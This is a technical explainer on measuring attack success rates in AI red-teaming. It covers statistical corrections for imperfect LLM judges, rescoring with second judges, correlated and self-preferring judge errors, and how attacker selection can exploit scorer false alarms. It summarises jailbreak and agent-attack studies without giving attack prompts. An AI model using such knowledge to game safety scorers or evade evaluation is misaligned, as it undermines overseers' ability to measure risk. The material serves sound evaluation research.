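$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h_j - s_j)$$

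In this invented example, a scorer grades 2,000 responses from 0 to 5, and people grade a random 50 of them. The scorer's mean on the other 1,950 is 1.80. On the labelled responses, the differences are:

| Human grade minus scorer's grade | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 4 | 14 | 27 | 5 |

The differences add up to −17, an average of −0.34. The scorer is too harsh by about a third of a grade, so the corrected mean is 1.80 − 0.34 = 1.46. If the scorer's grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected mean has a margin of error of 0.22. The 50 human grades alone average 1.40, with a margin of error of 0.39 if their standard deviation is 1.4.

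PPI is more precise here because the differences vary much less than the grades do. If the scorer's grades had the same spread but no relation to the human grades, subtracting them would only add noise, and the margin would grow to 0.57. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports cases where PPI needed more labels than an analysis that used the labels alone. In an analysis of deforestation, after the prediction model was replaced with a cruder one, PPI needed 40 labels to reach a significant result, compared with 35 without PPI. In a protein analysis with only 1,000 unlabelled items, PPI needed 869 labels, compared with 652 without it.

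### How much weight the scorer should get

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight *λ*, and choosing it well is known as power tuning:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar s_{\text{labelled}})$$

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The term in brackets is how much higher the scorer graded the unlabelled responses than the labelled ones. If the random sample happened to contain unusually mild responses, this term will tend to be positive and raise the estimate. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, even if the scorer is biased, so the weight affects only the precision.

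The weight that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(s)}$$

In the example, the best weight is 0.78. The scorer's mean on the labelled responses was 1.74, so the estimate becomes 1.40 + 0.78 × (1.80 − 1.74), or 1.45, with a margin of 0.20. Power tuning adds little here because the best weight is already fairly close to 1, the weight used without tuning. If the scorer were unrelated to the human grades, the best weight would be zero and the margin would return to 0.39, instead of growing to 0.57 as it would without tuning.

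In theory, power tuning never does worse than human labels alone, but the team has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ depends heavily on this small sample even with unlimited scored items.

GLIDE's *Standard annotation budget*, a guide to a Python library, applies PPI++ to 2,200 simulated chatbot conversations, 200 of which have human labels. The true rate of made-up information was 10%. The estimate from the judge alone was 5.5%, with an interval of 4.6–6.5% that excluded the true rate. The human labels alone gave 7.5% (3.8–11.2%). PPI++ gave 8.2% (5.4–11.1%), about as precise as an estimate from 328 human labels.

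*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples from the same population, even ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be under the paper's assumptions.

They also tried the methods on real data, in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. A random tenth of the human choices served as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But the judges were weak, with a *J* between .14 and .46. A textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be roughly 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ therefore gained nothing from the judges, though it widened the interval much less than the other corrections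 did.

### Planning the number of labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here *N* is the total number of scored responses, including the *n* labelled ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between the scorer's grades and the human grades. In the first example, with 20% of responses flagged, *ρ*² is .375, so 100 random labels are worth about 155. This table compares the methods for that campaign of 2,000 responses, using large-sample formulas:

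| Method | Margin with 100 random labels | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.2 points | about 470 |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | about 190 |
| Ordinary PPI | 6.8 points | about 200 |
| PPI++ | 5.5 points | about 120 |

Ordinary PPI, which gives the scorer full weight, does about as well as human labels alone because the best weight for this scorer is close to one half. Giving the scorer full weight beats ignoring it only when the best weight is above one half.

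The team has to guess *ρ*² before it has any labels. It can use the value from an earlier campaign, or try a pessimistic and an optimistic value and see how much the required number of labels changes.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (in red teaming, this would mean per attacker or target compared), with a minimum of 15. A scorer should have a *ρ*² of at least .4, which corresponds to a kappa of about .6 and makes each human label as informative as roughly one and a half labels without the scorer. Below .2, the scorer is not worth using. These thresholds come from simulations and concern whether the scorer saves enough labels to justify the effort. With 30 labels and 300 scored responses, a scorer with a *ρ*² of .4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

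The minimum of 30 is too low when errors are rare. If a scorer is wrong about 2% of responses, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of its mistakes. PPI then estimates the scorer's error as zero and reports the raw rate with far too narrow an interval. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per condition, one with a small error in each direction. This widens the interval, but only more labels can show which mistakes the scorer makes.

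### False findings at high agreement

A scorer that agrees well with people can still produce a false difference between two attackers. Statistical tests are normally set to report a difference 5% of the time when none exists. Arawjo simulated scorers with various biases and ran standard tests on their uncorrected grades. On five-point grades, these false positives were most common when quadratic-weighted kappa was between .80 and .90, a range that many researchers would call almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded .99. For yes-or-no grades, higher kappa reduced the risk, but one simulated scorer with a kappa of .81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

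Arawjo deliberately gave these scorers biases, and tests on unbiased scorers kept to a 5% false-positive rate. The simulations therefore show only that most findings based on accurate scorers could be false despite a high kappa. A likely reason is that a noisy scorer's random errors lower agreement and also hide its bias. A more consistent scorer has higher agreement, and with hundreds of grades per group, even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

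Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models graded 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. Each essay's score was the average of the six models' grades. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these scores had a quadratic-weighted kappa of .66 with the average of two trained human raters. In a test on all the raw scores, the topics differed (*p* = .0002), with significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics.

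The human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = .47). The models had graded essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low. A PPI-corrected test using the 120 labelled essays showed no significant difference either (*p* = .31). Arawjo repeated the labelling with 300 different random samples, and the corrected test was significant in 5.0% of them.

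If the four topics were four attackers, the same mistake would create a false ranking. The correction in this case hardly changed the estimated differences and mainly showed how uncertain they were, because 860 automated grades no longer counted as 860 human ones. Bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated example with a judge that favoured long answers, the raw scores showed no effect, but the corrected scores showed an improvement of 1.43 points on a 25-point scale.

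Arawjo therefore advises correcting every comparison, even when agreement is high. The labelled items must come from a random sample that nobody used to tune the scorer, or the correction will be too small.

### How many labels a scorer can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that under certain conditions, no correction can save more than half of the human labels. The starting point is that the value of each label can't grow by more than a factor of

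$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many responses the scorer grades. This holds for every unbiased method that uses only yes-or-no human labels and yes-or-no scores from random samples. A method that also models how the prompt affects the errors could do better.

The factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the human labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In the safety setting, the model succeeds when it gives a safe response. The limit therefore applies to red teaming when the judge is wrong at least as often as the model gives a severe response, which makes the judge no more accurate than one that never flags anything.

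Robust targets often meet this condition. If 5% of responses are severe, a scorer that flags all of them and an equal number of non-severe responses is right 95% of the time. Its *ρ*² is .47, so each human label is worth at most 1.9 labels used without the scorer. The HarmBench classifier from Gao's data would be wrong about 15% of responses from the same target, and each label would then be worth at most 1.24.

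That limit does not apply to the scorer in the running example, because it is wrong about 11.4% of responses, fewer than the 14.3% that are severe. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for PPI. If the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with *ε* no greater than one, the factor is at most 2/*ε*. In the example this bound is 2.5, but the scorer's *ρ*² of .375 limits the factor to 1.6.

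The theorem allows larger savings when grading is much easier than the task itself. For instance, checking whether an agent sent a forbidden email may be nearly error-free. Stratified sampling can also help, although the same bound on the value of a label applies within each stratum. Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot comparisons. The savings from yes-or-no judges exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Graded scores did somewhat better, and for these they prove a similar limit for PPI but not for every possible method.

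A scorer can agree closely with human labels without reducing the number of labels needed. If 5% of responses are severe and a scorer flags a random 5%, it agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and gives the correct overall rate. But its scores have zero correlation with those labels, so they can't replace any of them.

### When the labels come from a different campaign

The comparisons so far assume that people labelled a random sample of the campaign itself. If a team reuses labels from an earlier campaign to save money, each correction depends on a different assumption.

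Lee and colleagues say that the Rogan–Gladen correction is robust when the share of positive labels (here, severe responses) differs between the labelled sample and the new data. They assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same because both datasets use the same judge and prompt. PPI instead assumes that the average difference between human and automated grades stays the same, but that difference usually changes when severe responses become more or less common.

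The table shows the error that remains with unlimited data. In both cases, the true rate in the new campaign is 14.3%. In the first case, 40% of the old responses were severe, and the scorer's sensitivity of .8 and specificity of .9 have not changed. In the second case, the severe share has stayed at 14.3%, but specificity has fallen from .9 to .8.

| Estimate for the new campaign | Severe share changed | Specificity changed |
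|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary PPI | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| PPI++ | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Old human labels alone | 40.0% | 14.3% |

When only the share of severe cases changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction is exactly right and PPI++ is worse than no correction. When specificity changes, Rogan–Gladen removes little of the error. The estimate from the old human labels is correct in that case only because the share of severe cases happened to stay the same.

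A judge's error rates can change even if the judge and prompt stay the same, since new attackers may elicit responses that are harder to grade. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length and style can affect a judge. They suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long responses, though this requires more human labels.

Comparing two targets is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge had a *J* of only .09 on Gemma's answers and .38 on Qwen's. These were the estimated differences with that judge:

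| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models gave a much worse result than the raw scores, and the interval still lay entirely on the side of the wrong model. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference.

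Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with an interval for the difference in *J*. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that using a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the same judge included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

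Fiedler's study does not cover adaptive data collection, so its intervals may not suit a campaign in which earlier scores determine later attempts. A random sample of the finished log still gives an unbiased PPI estimate for that log with any fixed weight, no matter how the planner chose the attackers. But the estimate applies only to the planner's mix of attackers unless the team reweights by attacker.

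## What does rescoring with a second LLM show?

A second language model grades the stored transcripts without running the target again, so any difference between the two sets of grades comes from the grading and not from the target's behaviour. Offline rescoring therefore shows how much a reported rate depends on the choice of judge, but it can't show which judge is right.

### Running the second judge

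1. Freeze the transcripts. Keep the requests, responses, tool calls and tool results, including those from failed attempts.
2. Choose a judge from a different model family (a developer's line of related models) from the online scorer, and if possible from the attacker and the target too.
3. Test the prompt on other transcripts, then fix the prompt, the model version, the settings and the cutoff.
4. Remove the first score, its rationale and the attacker's name.
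5. Grade the transcripts, and record refusals, truncated answers and unreadable grades as separate outcomes.
6. Compare the two judges' grades item by item, then compare how they rank the attackers and targets.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) took several of these precautions in a pilot of 15 conversations. Three models graded each response from 1 to 5 without seeing one another's scores, and the log marked every case where a model graded its own response. Two of about 336 judge calls returned truncated output. The software recovered both scores but lost the written reasons.

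Refusals are potentially more serious. Owiredu-Ashley warns that a safety-trained judge may grade harmful text too leniently or refuse to process it. If it refuses, the missing grades would be concentrated among the worst responses. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 transcripts as severe and refuses to grade 50. The severe rate is 20% if the team counts the refusals as harmless, 21% if it drops them and 25% if it counts them all as severe. Publishing the number of refusals lets readers calculate that range.

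Both judges also need the same input. The *ADVERSA* judges received only the latest response. A judge given the whole conversation could disagree with them even if every judge applied the rubric perfectly.

### 178 attempts graded twice

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested AI agents that work with email, calendars and other office software. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, generated the attacks and judged each one a success, a partial success or a failure. To check these verdicts, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 regrade 178 stored attempts in which Haiku was also the target.

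| | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: success | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Haiku: partial | 2 | 24 | 1 | 27 |
| Haiku: fail | 0 | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 78 | 178 |

The judges gave the same verdict on 60 + 24 + 75 = 159 attempts, or 89.3%, for a kappa of .830. The benchmark's success rate counts partial successes as harm, which reduces the table to two categories:

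| | GPT-5.4: harm | GPT-5.4: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harm | 89 | 3 | 92 |
| Haiku: no harm | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 178 |

$$P_o = \frac{89+75}{178} = 0.9213, \qquad P_e = \frac{92 \times 100 + 86 \times 78}{178^2} = 0.5021$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9213 - 0.5021}{1 - 0.5021} \approx 0.842$$

The judges disagreed about harm in 14 attempts, and in 11 of these only GPT-5.4 found any. Its harm rate was 56.2%, compared with Haiku's 51.7%. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku's role as judge did not inflate the reported success rate. The evidence supports this only weakly. If neither judge were stricter than the other, 14 disagreements would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Which judge found more harm also depends on the cutoff, because GPT-5.4 graded all 11 as partial. When only full successes count, Haiku found more, 65 against 62.

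The paper calls the 11-to-3 split the opposite of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. That is true of Haiku as the attacker, since a judge that favoured its own model's attacks would credit too many of them. But Haiku was also the target, and a judge that was lenient towards its own model's behaviour would miss harms. The table shows that pattern if GPT-5.4 was right about the 11.

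The high agreement may not generalize, for two reasons. Each scenario specifies a concrete sign of success, such as an email to a particular address, so the judges had little to interpret. All 178 attempts were also against a single target, whereas the paper's main claim is about how eight targets rank, from 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing that ranking would require rescoring transcripts from several targets.

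### When the judge changes the rate by half

Agreement was much lower in *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which left more for the judges to decide. The study gave agents ordinary requests that could cause harm as information moved between services, for example if an agent posted a customer's details in a channel shared with another company. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each read the requests, the tool calls and the recorded state of the system, then decided whether material harm occurred, whether its cause was plausible and whether the user's requests were benign. A scenario counted as harmful only if both judges answered yes to all three questions.

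The table gives the harmful rate for 250 scenarios per target under each judge and each way of combining the judges. The kappas can be calculated from these four rates.

| Target | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Either judge | Both judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 50.0% | 19.6% | .37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 60.8% | 31.6% | .42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 33.2% | 18.0% | .60 |
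| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 28.4% | 7.6% | .30 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the target, Opus 5 flagged harm in 115 of 250 scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol as judge flagged harm in 59. The four targets rank in the same order in all four columns of rates, but the gaps between them vary by judge. GPT-5.6 Sol appears 17.2 points more vulnerable than DeepSeek-V4-Pro under one judge and only 1.2 points, or three scenarios, more vulnerable under the other.

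Jung and colleagues inspected all 192 scenarios that both judges called harmful and found no sign that the attacker had gamed the scoring. But the judges disagreed about whether another 239 were harmful. Jung and colleagues do not claim that either judge is more accurate. The most direct way to find out would be to have people label a sample of the disputed scenarios.

### Requiring both judges or accepting either

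Requiring both judges to flag a response removes false alarms that only one of them raises, but also discards severe responses that only one of them catches. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the combined rates are

$$Se_{\text{both}} = Se_1\,Se_2, \qquad Sp_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

Accepting either judge has the opposite effect:

$$Se_{\text{either}} = 1 - (1-Se_1)(1-Se_2), \qquad Sp_{\text{either}} = Sp_1\,Sp_2$$

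Suppose 20% of responses are severe, and each judge has a sensitivity of .8 and a specificity of .9. The last column shows the results if the judges make exactly the same mistakes.

| Rule | Reported rate, unrelated errors | Precision, unrelated errors | Reported rate, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 24.0% | 67% | 24.0% |
| Both judges | 13.6% | 94% | 24.0% |
| Either judge | 34.4% | 56% | 24.0% |

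If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the true rate of 20% lies between the "both" and "either" rates, but if their errors are identical, the two rates are equal and both wrong. A narrow gap between the rates can therefore mean that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. For the same reason, the true rate can be lower than the "both" rate.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the combined verdict of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels. The evaluators wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so their results would understate risk more in biology than in cybersecurity.

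### Agreement with a judge that is wrong

Liu and colleagues' study of a financial-services campaign shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor test of a new one. In that study, the 274 wins that Opus 4.8 wrongly credited were a targeted set, so they can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but they can be used to test whether another judge repeats known mistakes.

Liu and colleagues trained Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, on Opus's labels. Its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3% on 6,038 test turns. Such training tends to make a model reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. The team did not run Laya on the 274 false wins, so the 92.3% shows only how well Laya imitates Opus and does not establish that it judges attacks well.

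They did run Jev on them. Jev is a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. It agreed with Opus on only 80.3% of turns but correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false wins (81.4%). A judge that rejected everything would have caught all 274, so this rate should be compared with how often Jev rejects credited successes in general. In the general replay, it rejected 33.5% of the successes that Opus had credited, so it was much more likely to reject a known false win than an ordinary credited success.

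The two agreement figures are not directly comparable. The reported precision and recall imply that Opus counted about 21% of Laya's test turns and about 57% of Jev's as successes. On Laya's turns, a model that never reported a success would have agreed with Opus 79% of the time.

Gao's test of dedicated classifiers and prompted language models includes human labels for all 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier's results appeared earlier. The counts for the three prompted models can be calculated from Gao's reported precision and recall.

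| Judge | Severe responses found, of 270 | False alarms | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3.0% |
| Human labels | – | – | 45.3% |

Rescoring the classifier's results with Qwen2.5-7B lowers the success rate from 52.9% to 8.4%, but the classifier was much closer to the human labels. A team that saw only the drop might wrongly conclude that the classifier's rate was about six times too high. Qwen2.5-7B's 94% precision would not have revealed the problem, because precision does not count the 223 severe responses it missed.

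Gao recommends multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44.1%, close to the human rate, because the classifier misses few successful attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 7.9%, slightly further from the human rate than its uncorrected figure. The prompted models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these error rates are weak evidence about current frontier models. The comparison does show that a second judge can be much less accurate than the first.

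### A third model as referee

Some teams use another model to decide which judge is better. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs ready-made attacks and grades the responses mostly with fixed rules. They collected about 23,000 responses from three targets and graded them with both Garak's own evaluators and Grok-4.1.

The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. The 5% threshold is low, but the larger disagreements mean that some reported success rates depended mainly on the evaluator.

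GPT-5.2 then graded the responses from the 22 unstable categories as a referee, without seeing the earlier decisions. Garak's evaluators matched its grades 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time, although Garak's evaluators did better than Grok in four categories. Adding two weaker judges, GPT-4o and Phi-4, to Grok and taking a majority vote did not help. The vote matched GPT-5.2 on 88.1% of responses, compared with 89.3% for Grok alone.

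These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, although Erez and colleagues call them accuracy. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 responses. It matched 93% of those labels (kappa .85), with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about 7% of the time across all the responses, Grok's true agreement with people could be anywhere from 82%, if Grok repeats all of GPT-5.2's mistakes, to 96%, if it avoids them all. The corresponding range for Garak's evaluators is 65% to 79%. Grok would therefore still be ahead overall in the worst case, assuming that the 93% is accurate. The human check can't support conclusions about individual categories, because it averaged only eight labels in each.

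### What "independent" can mean

Researchers often call a second judge independent, but the word covers several different properties:

| Meaning | How to arrange or test it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't see the first score | Remove scores and rationales | Both judges may make the same mistake |
| The judge comes from another developer | Check who made each model | The models may have similar training data and habits |
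| The judge uses different evidence | Compare a reading of the text with a log of actions | Either source may be incomplete |
| The judges' errors are unrelated | Compare both judges with human labels | Few severe cases make the estimate imprecise |

Only unrelated errors justify the multiplication in the earlier formulas. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a measure of error correlation that can be written for severe responses as

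$$c = P(\text{both miss} \mid \text{severe}) - P(\text{first misses} \mid \text{severe})\,P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{severe})$$

Suppose people call 100 responses severe and each judge misses 20 of them. If the errors are unrelated, both judges miss about 4, *c* is zero, and they agree on about 68 of the 100. If both miss the same 15, *c* is .11 and they agree on 90, although neither judge is more accurate. Calculating *c* requires human labels, because the judges' grades alone don't establish which responses are severe.

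Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Replacing both judges with more accurate ones may therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

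The effect also appeared in judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges that work differently can still make the same errors. They compared Jev with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 grading decisions about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated the errors.

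Some of these may be differences in convention rather than mistakes. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower scores than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unwritten rating habits could explain this. Even so, two models with the same habit will agree with each other while both differ from the human labels. None of the texts came from attacks, but in red teaming, the three judges that all graded escalation chains as L4 also came from different developers, and judges can agree and still be wrong when attackers exploit a weakness the judges share.

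### Judges and their own model family

A judge from the same family as a target could also favour that target. This bias is hard to measure, since a judge may rate its own family highly just because the answers are good. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare one another's answers to 194 prompts, with no model judging its own answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased.

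That comparison mixed bias with quality, since Qwen gave the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families thus gained 7.6 points when judged by their own model. This advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and controlling for human preferences on a subset did not reduce it.

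Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that a judge can favour a familiar style without recognising its source. If so, hiding the models' names would do little to reduce the bias. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

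Self-preference is not universal, however. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how judges' scores deviated from human scores on answers from three models and found no significant preference for any model family. A team should therefore measure self-preference on its own transcripts.

The *X-AgentRed* results allow a rough check of this kind. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which belong to neither judge's family, Opus 5 reported harm rates 13.2 and 6.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Opus 5's rate was 22.4 points higher for the GPT target and 3.2 points lower for the Claude target. This pattern would appear if each judge were lenient towards its own family. But with four targets and no human labels, it could also reflect differences in the kinds of harm each target caused. Adding a judge from a family that is not being tested would help, though only human labels can show whether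 the Claude and GPT judges missed real harms.

### Anchoring the second judge to human labels

The offline judge needs validating too, but its grades make human labelling more efficient because the team can stratify the sample by whether the two judges agree. This example uses counts from the *AgentRedBench* check and invented human labels. People label all 14 attempts on which the judges disagree, plus a random 25 from each group on which they agree.

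| Judges' grades | Attempts | Labelled | Severe among labelled | Estimated severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: harm | 89 | 25 | 25 | 89 |
| Only GPT-5.4: harm | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Only Haiku: harm | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither: harm | 75 | 25 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 178 | 64 | 37 | 107 |

The estimated severe rate is 107 out of 178, or 60%. That is higher than the 58% from counting every attempt that either judge called severe, because both judges missed some of the same severe attempts. GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity is 97/107, or 91%, and Haiku's is 90/107, or 84%.

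If people had labelled only the 14 disputed attempts and assumed that the judges were right whenever they agreed, sensitivity would have appeared to be 99% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Haiku. Finding the cases that both judges missed requires labelling the attempts on which they agreed.

The team can then use these labels to correct the offline judge's rate with any method from the previous section, provided the calculation uses the sampling weights. If the team uses the labels to choose between judges or rewrite a prompt, they become a tuning set.

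A judge calibrated on human labels can be no better defined than those labels. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used labels from parents and clinicians to calibrate a panel of three language models that grades child-safety risks. When a second parent relabelled the responses to 30 prompts, the two sets of labels agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of .525. Where the two parents gave different labels, the panel can disagree with one and still match the other.

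## What happens to a score's accuracy once attackers are selected on it?

In an adaptive campaign, a scorer's grades help determine which responses it grades next, so selecting attackers on those grades can change the scorer's precision. An attacker can earn the same high score by eliciting a severe response or by eliciting a harmless one that the scorer mistakes for severe.

### Two attackers and a scorer that misses nothing

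In this invented example, the scorer flags every severe response. Attacker A elicits severe responses in 10% of attempts, and the scorer wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Attacker B elicits them in 4% of attempts, and the scorer wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Their average rewards are

$$r_A = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14.5\%, \qquad r_B = 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.20 = 23.2\%$$

A is two and a half times as effective as B, but B scores higher, so the planner favours B. The table shows what 1,000 attempts would produce under three allocations.

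| Attempts | Flagged | Severe | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for A, 500 for B | 189 | 70 | 37% | 87% |
| 50 for A, 950 for B | 228 | 43 | 19% | 81% |
| 950 for A, 50 for B | 149 | 97 | 65% | 94% |

Switching from equal use of both attackers to B alone raises the reported success rate from 19% to 23%, while the number of severe responses falls from 70 to 43. The scorer treats each attacker's responses as before, and only the mix of attackers has changed. A team that validated the scorer with equal use of both attackers and then ran a campaign with B alone would report a precision of 37%, about twice the true figure for that campaign.

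Giving both attackers more attempts makes the wrong choice more likely. B would have more flags than A about 70% of the time after 20 attempts each, and about 93% of the time after 100 each.

Selection can also improve precision. If the scorer wrongly flagged 12% of harmless responses from both attackers, A would earn the higher reward, and giving A 95% of the attempts would raise precision from 39% to 47%. Selection lowers precision when the weaker attacker triggers so many more false alarms that it earns a higher reward than the stronger one.

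*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a score that would probably mislead attacker selection. The paper tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. A rule that checks for refusal phrases ranked a translation-based attack first, with a 96.0% success rate. Qwen3-30B, a language model following a written rubric, ranked it last, at 2.7%. On one target, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. A planner rewarded by the phrase rule would have favoured this attack. The paper did not validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels, but those 31 translations suggest that the judge's figure is much closer to the truth.

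*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses.

### One flag in a hundred tries

Many papers count a request as a success if the scorer flags any of the responses to it. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false flag among *K* harmless responses is

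$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If *f* is 1%, this probability is 10% for 10 responses, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. Attacks on a target that never produced a severe response could therefore have a reported success rate of 63%. An attacker with 100 attempts per request would also look far better than one with 10, even if both always failed.

Real mistakes tend to cluster, which reduces the effect. If the 1% false-positive rate came entirely from a tenth of requests, each with a rate of 10%, then 100 attempts per request would produce false successes on only 10% of requests.

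*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also tested repeated attempts by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each. The refusal-phrase rule counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80% of them and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. One author read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, without a written criterion. Repeating the requests did seem to uncover real failures, but the phrase rule counted more than twice as many as the author did.

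The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes querying the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a judge flags a borderline harmless response on 30% of calls, five calls in a row would flag it only 0.2% of the time. But a severe response flagged on 90% of calls would be counted as a success only 59% of the time. The rule also doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes on every call.

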